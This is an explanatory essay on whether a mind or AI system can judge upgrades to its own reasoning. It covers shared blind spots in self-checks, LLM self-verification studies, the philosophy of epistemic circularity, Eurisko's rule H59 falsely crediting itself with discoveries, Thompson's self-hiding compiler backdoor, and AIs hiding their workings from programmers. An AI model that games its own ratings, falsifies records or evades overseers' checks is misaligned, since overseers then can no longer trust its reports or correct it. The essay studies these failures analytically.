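# Can a Mind Judge an Upgrade to Its Own Reasoning? The Circularity Problem

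## What is circular about judging your own upgrade?

The circularity problem in self-improvement is the difficulty of using one's own reasoning to judge whether a change to that reasoning would make it better. It arises when a person takes up a new habit of thought, or when a computer program can rewrite the code that produces its decisions. The reasoning that ​evaluates the change is the same reasoning the change would affect, so a flaw in it can also distort the evaluation. Philosophers use the term epistemic circularity for the general pattern of supporting the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. The problem is now a practical one for AI developers because some language models grade the outputs they train on.

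The *reasoner* is the agent or system whose way of thinking is to change, and the *candidate* is the proposed new version of it. A *check* is any procedure that decides whether the candidate is better than the current version, such as a mathematical proof, an exam or an evening of reflection. A *defect* is a feature of the candidate that makes its reasoning worse, whether or not anyone notices. The reasoner has to approve or reject the candidate, and it can err by approving one with a defect or by rejecting a real improvement.

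### Why the decision comes up

Better reasoning helps with almost any goal. A chess program wins more games if it evaluates positions faster, and a train-scheduling program causes fewer delays if it plans better. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on how powerful AI systems would behave, adds that a better algorithm helps on every later occasion. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalised the point in two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims, such as self-improvement, serve nearly all final goals.

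Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts both theses but disputes the usual conclusion. A more capable successor might have different aims and reason to push its predecessor aside, as many people fear AI will do to humans. A system that saw this risk and could not yet remove it would hold back from improving itself. Salib therefore predicts that AI will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the choice is left to the AIs. He notes that the argument needs only systems that act as if they had wants and fears. Whoever is right about the motive, a system that refuses an upgrade still has to judge it.

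Permanence makes an improvement attractive, but it also makes a mistake more serious, and it isn't obvious which changes are improvements. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area brings a loss in another. If one version of a program plays better chess and the other better poker, which one counts as the upgrade depends on the standard of comparison. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, include this dependence in their definition. A system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". They trace every failure of self-evaluation that they describe to the clause about the evaluator.

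### A forecaster with a faster rule

Suppose an agent forecasts the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a new bridge will open by June, by reading reports and stating a probability. It currently uses Bayes' rule in odds form, which multiplies the odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence. To keep the arithmetic simple, the reports in this example are independent, and each one either doubles or halves the odds of "yes". The agent starts at odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. After it reads three favourable reports and three unfavourable ones, its odds are 2 to 1 again because the doublings and halvings cancel.

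Under the candidate's faster rule, the agent gives full weight to reports that agree with its present view but only skims those that disagree, so a contrary report divides the odds by about 1.4 (the square root of 2) instead of 2. If the agent reads the same six reports, favourable and unfavourable in turn, the odds now finish at about 5.7 to 1, or 85%, so it has become much more confident even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

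This defect is easy to miss because the old and new rules give the same forecasts, only sooner with the new rule, on any question where all the reports agree with the agent's first view.

### Three judges

The current version can judge the candidate before the change, using its present way of weighing evidence (which is sound in this example), its memory of past forecasts, and its understanding of a rule it has not yet used. That understanding is the weak point. Suppose the agent reruns twenty old questions under the new rule, and the reports happened to agree in nearly all of them. The forecasts match and take less time, so the agent approves the change. Its reasoning was sound, but the questions barely tested how the new rule handles conflicting reports.

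If the candidate really is more intelligent, the current version has to test intelligence above its own level, which Yampolskiy considers an unsolved problem. The current version may also not understand itself well enough to predict what a change would do, just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. Yampolskiy adds that a system might start out capable of complete self-analysis and lose that ability as it grows more complex. The testing problem is less serious for forecasting, where a poor forecaster can still count how often a good one was right, than for questions whose answers nobody can look up.

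The new version can judge after the change. It knows from use what the old version could only predict, but it weighs that experience with the new rule. Suppose the forecaster has made the switch and gives odds of 2 to 1 that it was an improvement. Over some months it sees nine results, in three rounds of one good and then two bad. Under the old rule, these results would bring the odds down to 1 to 4, a 20% probability that the change was for the better. Under the new rule, every good result doubles the odds, and it takes two bad results to halve them. The forecaster therefore finishes at 67%, exactly where it started, despite seeing twice as many failures as successes. It has counted every result and made no arithmetic mistakes, but the defect that distorts its forecasts about bridges also distorts its review of itself.

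The third judge is outside both versions. It can be a person, another program, or the record of what happened. Its verdict depends on its own competence and on access to the reasoner's forecasts. In the bridge example, it can wait until June to see what happens. Developers who do not want to wait often use a *held-out test*, whose questions and answers they kept from the agent while changing it. Because the agent never saw the questions, it cannot have fitted its new rule to them.

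Such a test usually returns a *proxy score*, a measurable score used in place of the quality that matters. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Over many questions like the one about the bridge, with balanced reports and a first view that turns out right two times in three, the current rule gives 67% each time and scores 0.222 in the long run. The candidate gives 85% and scores 0.256, so the score reveals the candidate's defect, given enough questions.

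A test of ten questions may not reveal the defect. If the first view happens to be right in eight of them, the candidate scores 0.163, lower than the current rule's 0.178, and the defect looks like an improvement. The first view will be right in eight or more about 30% of the time. The result is misleading only because the test is short, since nobody has cheated and the test is outside the reasoner.

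A proxy can mislead even more badly than that. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its designers define success as a high number in the register, a small program that simply increases the number will score higher than any program that plays chess. He recommends defining the goal by what should happen in the world. This is good advice, but checking an upgrade still requires something to measure.

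An outside judge is also rarely fully independent. Someone has to pick the questions, choose the score and act on the result. If the forecaster does these things itself, the check depends partly on its own judgment, including how it weighs a bad result as evidence against its current view.

### Competence and goals

Much of the AI literature on self-modification concerns a different question, whether an agent's goals survive the change. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and, after a mutation or malicious suggestion, acquires the goal of burning them. Salib's cautious AIs have a similar fear. He assumes that the successor would be more capable, and the danger is what it would do with that capability. The forecaster has the opposite problem. It aims for accurate forecasts as firmly after the change as before, but its forecasts become less accurate.

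Still, the two questions share a structure. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in "Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?", that an AI will repair itself according to "its current conception of what counts as a 'flaw.'" The passage is about goals, but the argument also applies to standards of evidence.

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that the goal question needs special attention. He argues that if an agent shares our values and estimates quantities as well as people do, it can estimate the value of a future that contains its successor as it would any other quantity. It will not predictably overrate or underrate that value, and it will choose accordingly. This argument applies to the forecaster before the change,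 as long as it estimates the candidate as well as it estimates other things. It does not apply to the forecaster after the change, whose errors are predictable, or to a reasoner that had such a fault from the start. The argument assumes that the agent estimates well, which is what the competence question puts in doubt.

Christiano also considers a worry closer to this one. Designers might leave a valid pattern of reasoning out of the first AI, which would then regard that pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too. He is sceptical, because a reasoner that tries to predict things will come to accept, at least provisionally, whatever patterns lead to correct predictions. That seems right if the reasoner gives its failed predictions their proper weight, but if it discounts them, the pressure to correct itself is much weaker, and how much weaker depends on the size of the defect.

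### The worry in AI writing

An early example is Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. It created its own rules of thumb and rated the worth of each one. One new rule quickly rose to almost the highest possible rating. Lenat and his colleagues found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing. It could do this because Eurisko's rules were able to change the information used to rate them.

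Yudkowsky wrote about the problem from 2001 in his work on seed AI, his term for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He accepted that some circularity might be impossible to remove, since the whole goal system judges its own parts and has to survive that judgment. He worried less about plain mistakes than about changed goals, because a mind that is still trying to do the right thing can notice a mistake, trace its source and repair it. He also expected mistakes to become rarer as intelligence grew. But he described a case in which an innocent early error wrecks the goal system before the AI is intelligent enough to search its own code for faults. The circularity problem also appears in his discussion of safeguards against an AI that hides its workings from its programmers. He observed that a safeguard should not depend on the future AI's own opinion of whether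 the hiding is justified, because the situation to guard against is mostly the one in which that AI is mistaken.

In *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2007) proposed that an AI just able to take part in its own design would work on small components. Its programmers would supply simple, clear-cut measures of performance, so the first checks would come from outside the system. He noted that the ability to invent a new algorithm does not imply the ability to invent a better one. He also pointed out that each component the AI improves becomes partly the AI's own product, so a later improvement to the AI also improves the cause of that component. By the same reasoning, a defect in the AI is a defect in the cause of that component.

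Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, unless something counteracts the tendency. In the talk, he argued that self-modification is so sensitive that a system will try to understand itself in detail before it starts. He treats this self-study as a check against subtle changes of goals, but doesn't consider subtle changes in the quality of the self-study.

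The circularity problem comes up in Yampolskiy's 2015 collection of objections to recursive self-improvement. One objection rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory which says that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. A system that searched blindly through all programs for a better version of itself would run into this limit. Yampolskiy grants that a system that designs its successor for a purpose can avoid it, so the theorem is a weak objection to forecasts of self-improvement. He also cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis on the structures at the top of a self-improving system, which direct everything below them and have no higher module to assess them.

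Yampolskiy's other objection is the closest to the forecaster's case. Errors that do not hurt performance are very hard to detect, so they can build up from one generation of the software to the next and may eventually cause malfunctions, including mistakes in evaluating later generations. He argued this by analogy with mutations in living things and did not measure how fast such errors would build up, since he knew of no working software at the time that improved itself recursively.

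By July 2026, Chen and colleagues could describe parts of the process as engineering practice. Nearly all the papers they surveyed concern what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator and a human usually audits the outcome. Systems that generate, validate and apply their own changes without human review are rare in the published research. Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential of these to be systems that also rewrite their own definition of "better". It is harder to know how common such systems are inside the leading AI companies, because the survey covers only what the companies publish.

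## How can a flaw in reasoning escape a check that uses the same reasoning?

The forecaster that reviewed its own switch to the faster rule counted every result correctly and still reached the wrong verdict. This was a *shared failure*, in which one fault spoils both the reasoning and the check on it. This can happen when the new version runs the check itself, as that forecaster did. It can also happen when the current version already has the fault, so that it designs a faulty candidate and sees nothing wrong with it. Or the candidate may be able to alter the records or tools that the check relies on, which can spoil the check even if whoever runs it reasons well. Repeating a check will probably catch a defect that the first try missed by bad luck, but it does little against a shared failure.

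### What a blind spot does to the odds

Suppose 10% of candidates are defective, and a check catches 95% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of good candidates. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are defective and 900 are good. The check passes 5 of the defective ones and 855 of the good ones, so a candidate that passes has a 5/860 chance of being defective, or about 0.6%.

Now suppose that 60% of the defects also disable the check, so that it approves the candidate regardless. The check approves those 60 defective candidates and misses 5% of the other 40, which is 2 more. These 62 pass along with the same 855 good candidates, so the probability that an approved candidate is defective rises to 62/917, or about 6.8%. Testing the check with planted faults may not reveal the problem. If none of the planted faults disables the check, it will score 95%, even though it catches only 38% of the defects that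 actually occur.

An obvious response is to repeat the check and approve only candidates that pass every time. Let p be the share of candidates that are defective, b the share of defects that blind the check, m the rate at which an unblinded check misses a defect, and f the rate at which it rejects good candidates. If a blinding defect blinds every repetition, a candidate that has passed n checks is defective with probability

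p[b + (1 − b)mⁿ] / {p[b + (1 − b)mⁿ] + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ}

The table compares this case with two others. In one, no check is blind to any defect, and in the other, each check independently has a 60% chance of being blind to a given defect.

| Checks passed | No blindness | Separate blindness | Shared blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.2% | 10.0% |

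Without blindness, three independent checks almost remove the risk, leaving about 1 defective candidate in 62,000 approvals. If the checks share the same blindness, the risk is slightly higher after three checks than after one, because the 60 blinding defects pass every time while the number of good candidates that pass falls from 855 to about 772. A candidate that passes ten such checks in a row has a 10% chance of being defective, the same as before any checks.

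Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. In a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and in those each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would rarely all pick the suspect, so when ten do, it suggests the line-up was biased. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant if all the judges condemned him to death.

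A bad line-up can contain a guilty or an innocent suspect, so a very long run of identifications brings the probability of guilt back towards 50%. The reasoner is worse off than the court in this respect, because the check in the upgrade model is blind only when there is a defect. A very long run of approvals therefore makes a defect almost certain.

A partly blinded check can still work if it is repeated enough times. Suppose it rejects 10% of the defects that blind it, twice the rate at which it rejects good candidates. Bringing the risk below 1% then takes 35 checks, which together reject about five in six good candidates. Blindness can also matter when it is rare. If only 1% of defects blind the check, the risk after three approvals is about 1 in 760, roughly eighty times what it would be if none did.

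The 60% is an assumption, and the real figure is difficult to measure because a check that approves many bad candidates may simply be lenient, rather than share their flaws. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of AI models that answer questions about medical images, addresses this by looking only at answers already known to be wrong. It tests whether a model accepts its own wrong answers more often than those of other models, after allowing for how lenient each model is and how convincing each model's errors are. Similarity between models also seems to matter. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), the more a model's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more likely it was to accept wrong ones. Errors are also correlated between models, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are worth only about two independent votes.

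A simple prompt can fix some of these failures. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have had the knowledge to correct it in both places. Across 14 openly available models that were not trained to reason at length, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of the gap. But when Tsui took errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the same knowledge when checking as when answering, and no prompt can be relied on to supply it.

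### Defects that show and defects that are rare

Whether a defect escapes the check depends largely on its effects. Some defects cause obvious errors. If a candidate forecaster doubles the probability instead of the odds, the first favourable report turns 67% into 133%. This is clearly wrong whether or not the bridge opens. The current version will catch the error even if its judgment is poor in other ways, as long as it can still tell that a probability cannot exceed 100%.

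Other defects rarely show up. Suppose the candidate keeps counting a favourable newspaper story after the newspaper retracts it. If retractions come up in one question in 200, twenty old questions chosen at random have less than a 10% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 600 questions. A longer test therefore solves the problem, provided that the questions are random. If the reasoner chooses them, it may leave out retractions because it didn't think of them, which is also why it left them out of the rule. The defect is then a shared failure, and a test of any length could miss it.

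Eurisko, the self-modifying program from the early 1980s, produced defects of this kind when it tried to speed up its own code. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* (1983) describes a general rule that recommended replacing a function with a faster one that could often be used in its place. Following this rule, Eurisko replaced a test of whether two items are equal with a faster test that recognises only some equal items. Such substitutions occasionally improved the program, but most were bugs, because the program needed replacements that worked more reliably than the rule required.

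### Reasoners that approve of themselves

A *self-endorsing defect* makes the reasoning that contains it look good by that reasoning's own standards. The forecaster's faster rule is one, because it discounts bad news about itself along with other contrary reports. While the forecaster thinks well of the change, two bad results cancel one good one, so its opinion holds steady when one result in three is good. If the record is worse than that, the forecaster will eventually turn against the change, whereas a forecaster with the sound rule would do so once more than half the results were bad. If the rule gave contrary evidence only a tenth of its proper weight, the forecaster would turn against the change only when fewer than one result in eleven was good. The defect can therefore hide moderate harm indefinitely, but it would have to be very severe to hide a disaster.

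Something similar happens in AI training when a model's own confidence helps set its reward. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that such rewards are systematically too high for confident mistakes, so training strengthens the errors the model is most sure of. They call this a self-confirming loop and note that it can happen without anyone cheating.

In the most extreme case, failure makes the reasoner more confident. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines minds that believe the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep using a way of thinking that never works, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" The philosopher Wesley Salmon described a similar rule of inference in *The Problem of Induction*, by which people predict that the next case will have a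 property because most cases so far lacked it. If most Italians they have met are dark-eyed, they conclude that the next one will have light eyes. Because the rule usually fails, people who apply it to its own record conclude that it will succeed next time.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. A forecaster with one success in ten forecasts would therefore give its next forecast a 2/12, or 17%, chance of success. An anti-inductive forecaster swaps successes and failures in the formula, so it gets 83% from the same record. In a world with any regularity it will keep failing, and each failure will make it more confident in its next forecast, while only a run of successes could make it doubt itself.

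Nobody is likely to build such a forecaster by accident, and anyone watching from outside would soon notice its poor record. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains this bad at reasoning. Still, the case shows that a check can be perfectly consistent, use all the evidence and give exactly the wrong answer. Salmon reports that the philosopher Max Black would reject the rule because we have independent grounds for thinking it faulty, but a reasoner that has only this rule lacks those grounds.

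In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis defined precisely what it means for a way of reasoning to approve of itself. He used "inductive method" to mean a systematic way of letting evidence govern degrees of belief. Such a method can estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including its own. It *recommends* a method if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate, and it is *immodest* if it recommends itself. But the recommendation depends on which method makes the estimate. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. Such rankings do not help a reader who does not already know which magazine to trust.

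Both versions of the forecaster are immodest if they judge accuracy by the Brier score, where lower is better. In the example with balanced reports, the current version puts the chance of "yes" at 67%, so it expects its own forecast to score 0.222 and the candidate's forecast of 85% to score 0.256. The candidate puts the chance at 85%, so it expects to score 0.128 and the current version to score 0.161. Each version recommends itself without making a mistake in its calculation, so only the outcomes can show which was right.

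Lewis thought that a method had to be immodest, because anyone who fully trusted a method that rated a rival more highly would have to switch to the rival. But he didn't think immodesty was sufficient, because it is too easy to achieve. His example is a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

He also found a less fanciful example. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a family of methods that differ only in their caution, measured by a number called lambda. Each method adds lambda imaginary cases, spread equally over all the possibilities, to the cases actually observed, and uses the combined frequencies as its estimates. A high lambda keeps the estimates near their starting point until plenty of evidence has come in. Lewis calculated that, with one standard measure of accuracy, exactly one method in the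 family comes out as the most accurate by its own estimates on any given evidence. When all the observed cases are alike, that method has a lambda of zero, so someone using it who had seen a single bridge open on time would be certain that the next one will too.

Lewis called this a clear case of unreason. He kept the requirement of immodesty and preferred to give up the measure of accuracy. His uniqueness result also depends on how a method estimates accuracy. If the estimate ignores circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out, every method in the family recommends itself, so the requirement eliminates none of them. Either way, we learn very little from a reasoner's report that its candidate looks best by the candidate's own standards.

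### When the standard of success changes

A defect can also change how success is measured without changing how evidence is weighed. Suppose the candidate forecaster replaces the Brier score with a count of hits, where a hit is any forecast that gave more than 50% to what actually happened. In the example with balanced reports, the first view is right two times in three, so the current rule's 67% and the candidate's 85% score the same number of hits. The count doesn't penalize the candidate's overconfidence, and the candidate wins because it is faster.

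An outsider who repeated the calculation with the new score would get the same result, so honest record-keeping is not enough. Someone has to ask whether the new score measures what the customer needs from the forecasts. It may, if she only wants to know whether to expect the bridge by June. But if she must decide how much to spend on a ferry in case the bridge is late, the difference between 67% and 85% could cost her money. Whether the change of standard is a defect therefore depends on how she uses the forecasts, which neither the reports nor the results can show.

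Chen and colleagues describe a related failure, which they call frame lock-in. A self-improving system can be stable, honest and well supplied with outside evidence, and still pursue an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. Other failures show up in quantities the system already tracks, such as a shrinking variety of outputs, but noticing this one requires criteria other than the system's own. The evidence so far is scattered. In one of their examples, AI agents rediscovering the laws of a simulated physical world reached the correct answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted, so a check on the answer alone would have passed them.

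### A compiler that hid its own fault

A check can share the flaw it is meant to catch even in a system without a mind. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed this in his Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into binary code a computer can run. The compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so each version translated the next.

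Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this. Suppose programmers want the compiler to translate "\v" into 11, the character code for a vertical tab. The existing compiler can't translate the symbol, so they first write the number 11 into the new compiler's source and compile it. The resulting binary can translate "\v", so they can then replace the 11 in the source with "\v" itself. Every later compiler will inherit the number from the binary before it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

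An innocent mistake could spread in the same way. If a programmer typed 12 instead of 11 at the first step, the source would look correct after the second, and each new compiler would still get the symbol wrong.

Thompson used the mechanism deliberately. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it translated the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler translated a compiler, it inserted both alterations into the new one. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and restored the clean source. A programmer could then read every line of the source, find nothing wrong and recompile everything, but the fault would remain because the faulty compiler was used to recompile it.

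The programmer Russ Cox obtained the original code from Thompson and ran it for *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), a post on his blog research!rsc. The code dates from 1975 and consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. One instruction switches the alteration off whenever a user asks to see an intermediate stage of the compiler's work, so this check, too, finds nothing. Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler. The group noticed something odd because a bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself, and the alteration had not been designed to disguise the file's size. They eventually got a clean version, though by Thompson's account they never found out what had been wrong. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) describes a later remedy by the computer scientist David A. Wheeler, "diverse double-compiling",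 which uses a second compiler.

### A rule that took the credit

Eurisko's best-known fault was a rule, H59, that added its own name to the listed discoverers of other rules' conjectures. Eurisko rated rules partly by what they had discovered. H59 falsified the record of those discoveries without hidden code or any change to the rating standard.

The ratings were more reliable when the result did not depend on how credit was assigned. Eurisko also designed fleets for a space war game, and it initially rated one type of gun at 500 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Over dozens of simulated battles, the rating fell to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to make the gun useless. Eurisko's fleets won the game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982.

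Lenat and his colleagues found H59 by closely watching what it did, and then had trouble preventing that kind of trick. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard written there. The team finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Another of Eurisko's rules was that all machine-written rules were terrible and should be eliminated. The machine had written this rule too, and it was among the first to be deleted when Eurisko applied it. It did not last because it was not, in Lewis's terms, immodest. H59 gave Eurisko no such reason to delete it, and it stayed until people investigated. A system that edits itself by its own ratings will tend to remove defects that lower their own ratings and keep those that raise them.

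## Is a check worth anything if it relies on what it checks?

Lenat's team could correct Eurisko because they didn't have to rely on it to judge it. But anyone who wants to find out whether perception, memory and reasoning are reliable has to use at least some of them to do so. The name for this problem, *epistemic circularity*, is recent, but philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether such an inquiry can achieve anything.

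### The problem of the criterion

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of about the second century AD, argued that people who disagree need a criterion, a standard for telling true beliefs from false ones. But they also disagree about the criterion. To settle that dispute, they would already have to know which beliefs are true, which is what they wanted the criterion for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* restates the problem for sources of belief, such as eyesight or memory. Suppose we can trust a source only after learning that it is reliable, and can learn this only by comparing its results with things we already know. Then we need a second source for those things, and a third to check the second. We have only a few sources, so we soon come back to one we have already used.

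The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in the twentieth century as two questions: what do we know, and how can we tell whether we know it? Answering either one seems to require answering the other first. Chisholm started with particular things he took himself to know and looked for a criterion that fitted them. Others started with a criterion and counted as knowledge whatever met it. Chisholm admitted that his starting point begged the question, but he thought every other starting point did too.

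In a comment on Worley's post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), AI alignment researcher Abram Demski complains that the name covers several different problems. One is whether anyone can know anything for certain. Another is whether a chain of reasons can end without going in a circle or stopping at something unsupported. Demski thinks the first need not trouble anyone who works with probabilities. That includes a reasoner considering an upgrade, which needs to know how far a favourable result should raise its confidence but doesn't have to be certain that the candidate is better.

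The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that some favourable results should not raise our confidence at all. If we doubt a man's honesty, he wrote, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him, and it is just as absurd to use reasoning to prove that reasoning can be trusted. Reid still trusted reasoning, because he held that the reliability of our faculties is a first principle, which common sense tells us directly. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this means relying on common sense to show that common sense is reliable.

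### A track record for eyesight

The philosopher William Alston gave epistemic circularity its name and its standard example. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers how someone might show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations people normally meet. The simplest way is to examine its record:

1. On one occasion, a person looked out of the kitchen window and formed the belief that there was a goldfinch outside.
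2. There was a goldfinch outside.
3. A large and varied sample of other beliefs based on the senses gives the same result in, say, 97% of cases.
4. Therefore sense perception is reliable.

The step from the sample to the conclusion is ordinary induction. The problem is in the second line, because someone had to look outside to find out whether the goldfinch was there. A camera would not help, since someone has to look at the photograph. Nor would an ecology advanced enough to deduce the bird's presence, as astronomers deduced the existence of Neptune, because it would rest on observations. Arguing that the senses must be reliable because they let us make successful predictions has the same problem, since we use our senses to see whether the predictions came true. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in a book section also called *Epistemic Circularity*, adds the case of scientists who study how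 often human beliefs are true. They have to use their own human faculties to find out what people believe and whether those beliefs are true.

An argument is logically circular when its conclusion is one of its premises. Alston's argument isn't, because its premises are about goldfinches, not the reliability of the senses. But the person who collects those premises takes that reliability for granted in practice, perhaps without having thought about it. A creature that could detect goldfinches in some other way could use the same argument without circularity.

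Alston concluded, surprisingly, that the argument can justify its conclusion even for us. He holds that someone who seems to see a goldfinch, and has no particular reason for doubt, may reasonably believe it is there without first showing that eyesight is reliable. The premises are then justified before anyone reaches the conclusion, so they can support it. Some philosophers would also require her to have grounds for trusting her eyes. Alston replies that the same reasoning would require grounds for trusting the combination of her eyes and those grounds, and so on without end. If we have to stop somewhere, he suggests, we may as well stop at the start.

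He did accept two limits. The argument cannot persuade anyone who truly doubts the senses, because that person will also doubt its premises. And nobody can have what he called fully reflective justification, which requires an argument for every premise, including the premises of those arguments, until no question remains. If we try to justify trusting the senses this way, we return within a few steps to the claim we started from. He compared justifying beliefs to tying things down with rope, where we can secure any one thing as firmly as we like but cannot also tie down every rope.

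In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston conceded more. He granted that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, we could use its record to show that it was. But people who ask which sources to trust want to separate the good from the bad, and he said that giving them this answer is "to offer a stone instead of bread." A reasoner considering an upgrade is asking the same kind of question.

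### The gauge that always agreed with itself

The best-known case against circular arguments comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. He imagines Roxanne, whose car has a fuel gauge that works well, although she has no evidence that it does. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this on many days, she concludes from its perfect record that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this *bootstrapping*, and nearly everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge.

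In *Bootstrapping*, the philosopher Stewart Cohen applies the case to our own faculties. He imagines testing his colour vision by using it to judge colours, then noting that it was right each time. He calls the general difficulty the problem of easy knowledge. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, retells Cohen's other standard example. Cohen's son worries that a red-looking table in a furniture shop may be a white one under red lights. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not white under red lights. Each step seems harmless, but the answer should not reassure the boy.

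Roxanne's mistake is hard to locate. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, points out that if she may believe each day's reading, she can hardly avoid concluding that the gauge is reliable. A gauge that showed one of five possible readings at random would be right ten days running only about once in ten million tries. If she really knew that hers had been right for ten days, it would be unreasonable to stay undecided about its reliability. Barnett therefore argues that she went wrong at the start, by believing the first reading without justification.

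Another diagnosis is that the procedure as a whole can come out only one way. Barnett credits the philosopher Michael Titelbaum with a ban on such "no-lose investigations". In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Roxanne compares the gauge with itself, so she is certain to find agreement whether the gauge works or not. Both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay the same however many days she continues.

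Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, adds that crystal balls and tea leaves could earn a perfect record by the same method, so such a record is no reason to trust anything. He says a real check on the gauge would be to see whether the needle falls as the car is driven and rises after a visit to the petrol station, a test that a stuck gauge would fail.

### Using the mind one has

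Some philosophers defend circular reasoning only where there is no doubt to remove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bergmann holds that a person who has no doubts about a faculty can come to know through that faculty that it is reliable. Once she seriously doubts it, she loses her grounds for the beliefs that come from it, so she cannot use them to remove the doubt. This view explains a good deal, but not why Roxanne, who never doubted her gauge, still learned nothing. It is also little help to a reasoner testing an upgrade, which runs the test because it doesn't know whether to trust the candidate.

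Other defences appeal to necessity. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared our basic assumptions to hinges, which must stay put if the door is to turn. Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to rely on such assumptions without evidence, and Alston later argued that we have no practical alternative to the ways of forming beliefs that are firmly rooted in our lives. The usual objection is that this makes it sensible to trust our senses without making them more likely to be right. A simpler objection applies to an upgrade, which the reasoner can reject even though it can't do without its present faculties.

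In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky also argues that he must examine his own mind with the mind he has, because he has nothing else to use, and that even a decision to trust a computer program instead would be his own. He distinguishes this from refusing to examine an assumption. He points out that people who leave a religion notice unanswered prayers and grow doubtful while they are still believers, rather than first emptying their minds and starting again.

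Yudkowsky does not accept every circular argument. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The first claim supports both, but we have no plausible account of how the writing came to match the facts. We do have one for human brains, because natural selection tested them against the world. Demski agrees with the general approach but notes that the essay provides no working method for telling good circular arguments from bad ones, and Yudkowsky concedes that people with bad ones will claim to have good ones. His reply also works better for an old mind than for a new one. A candidate written last week has no history of survival, so its good opinion of itself is closer to the claims on the sheet of paper.

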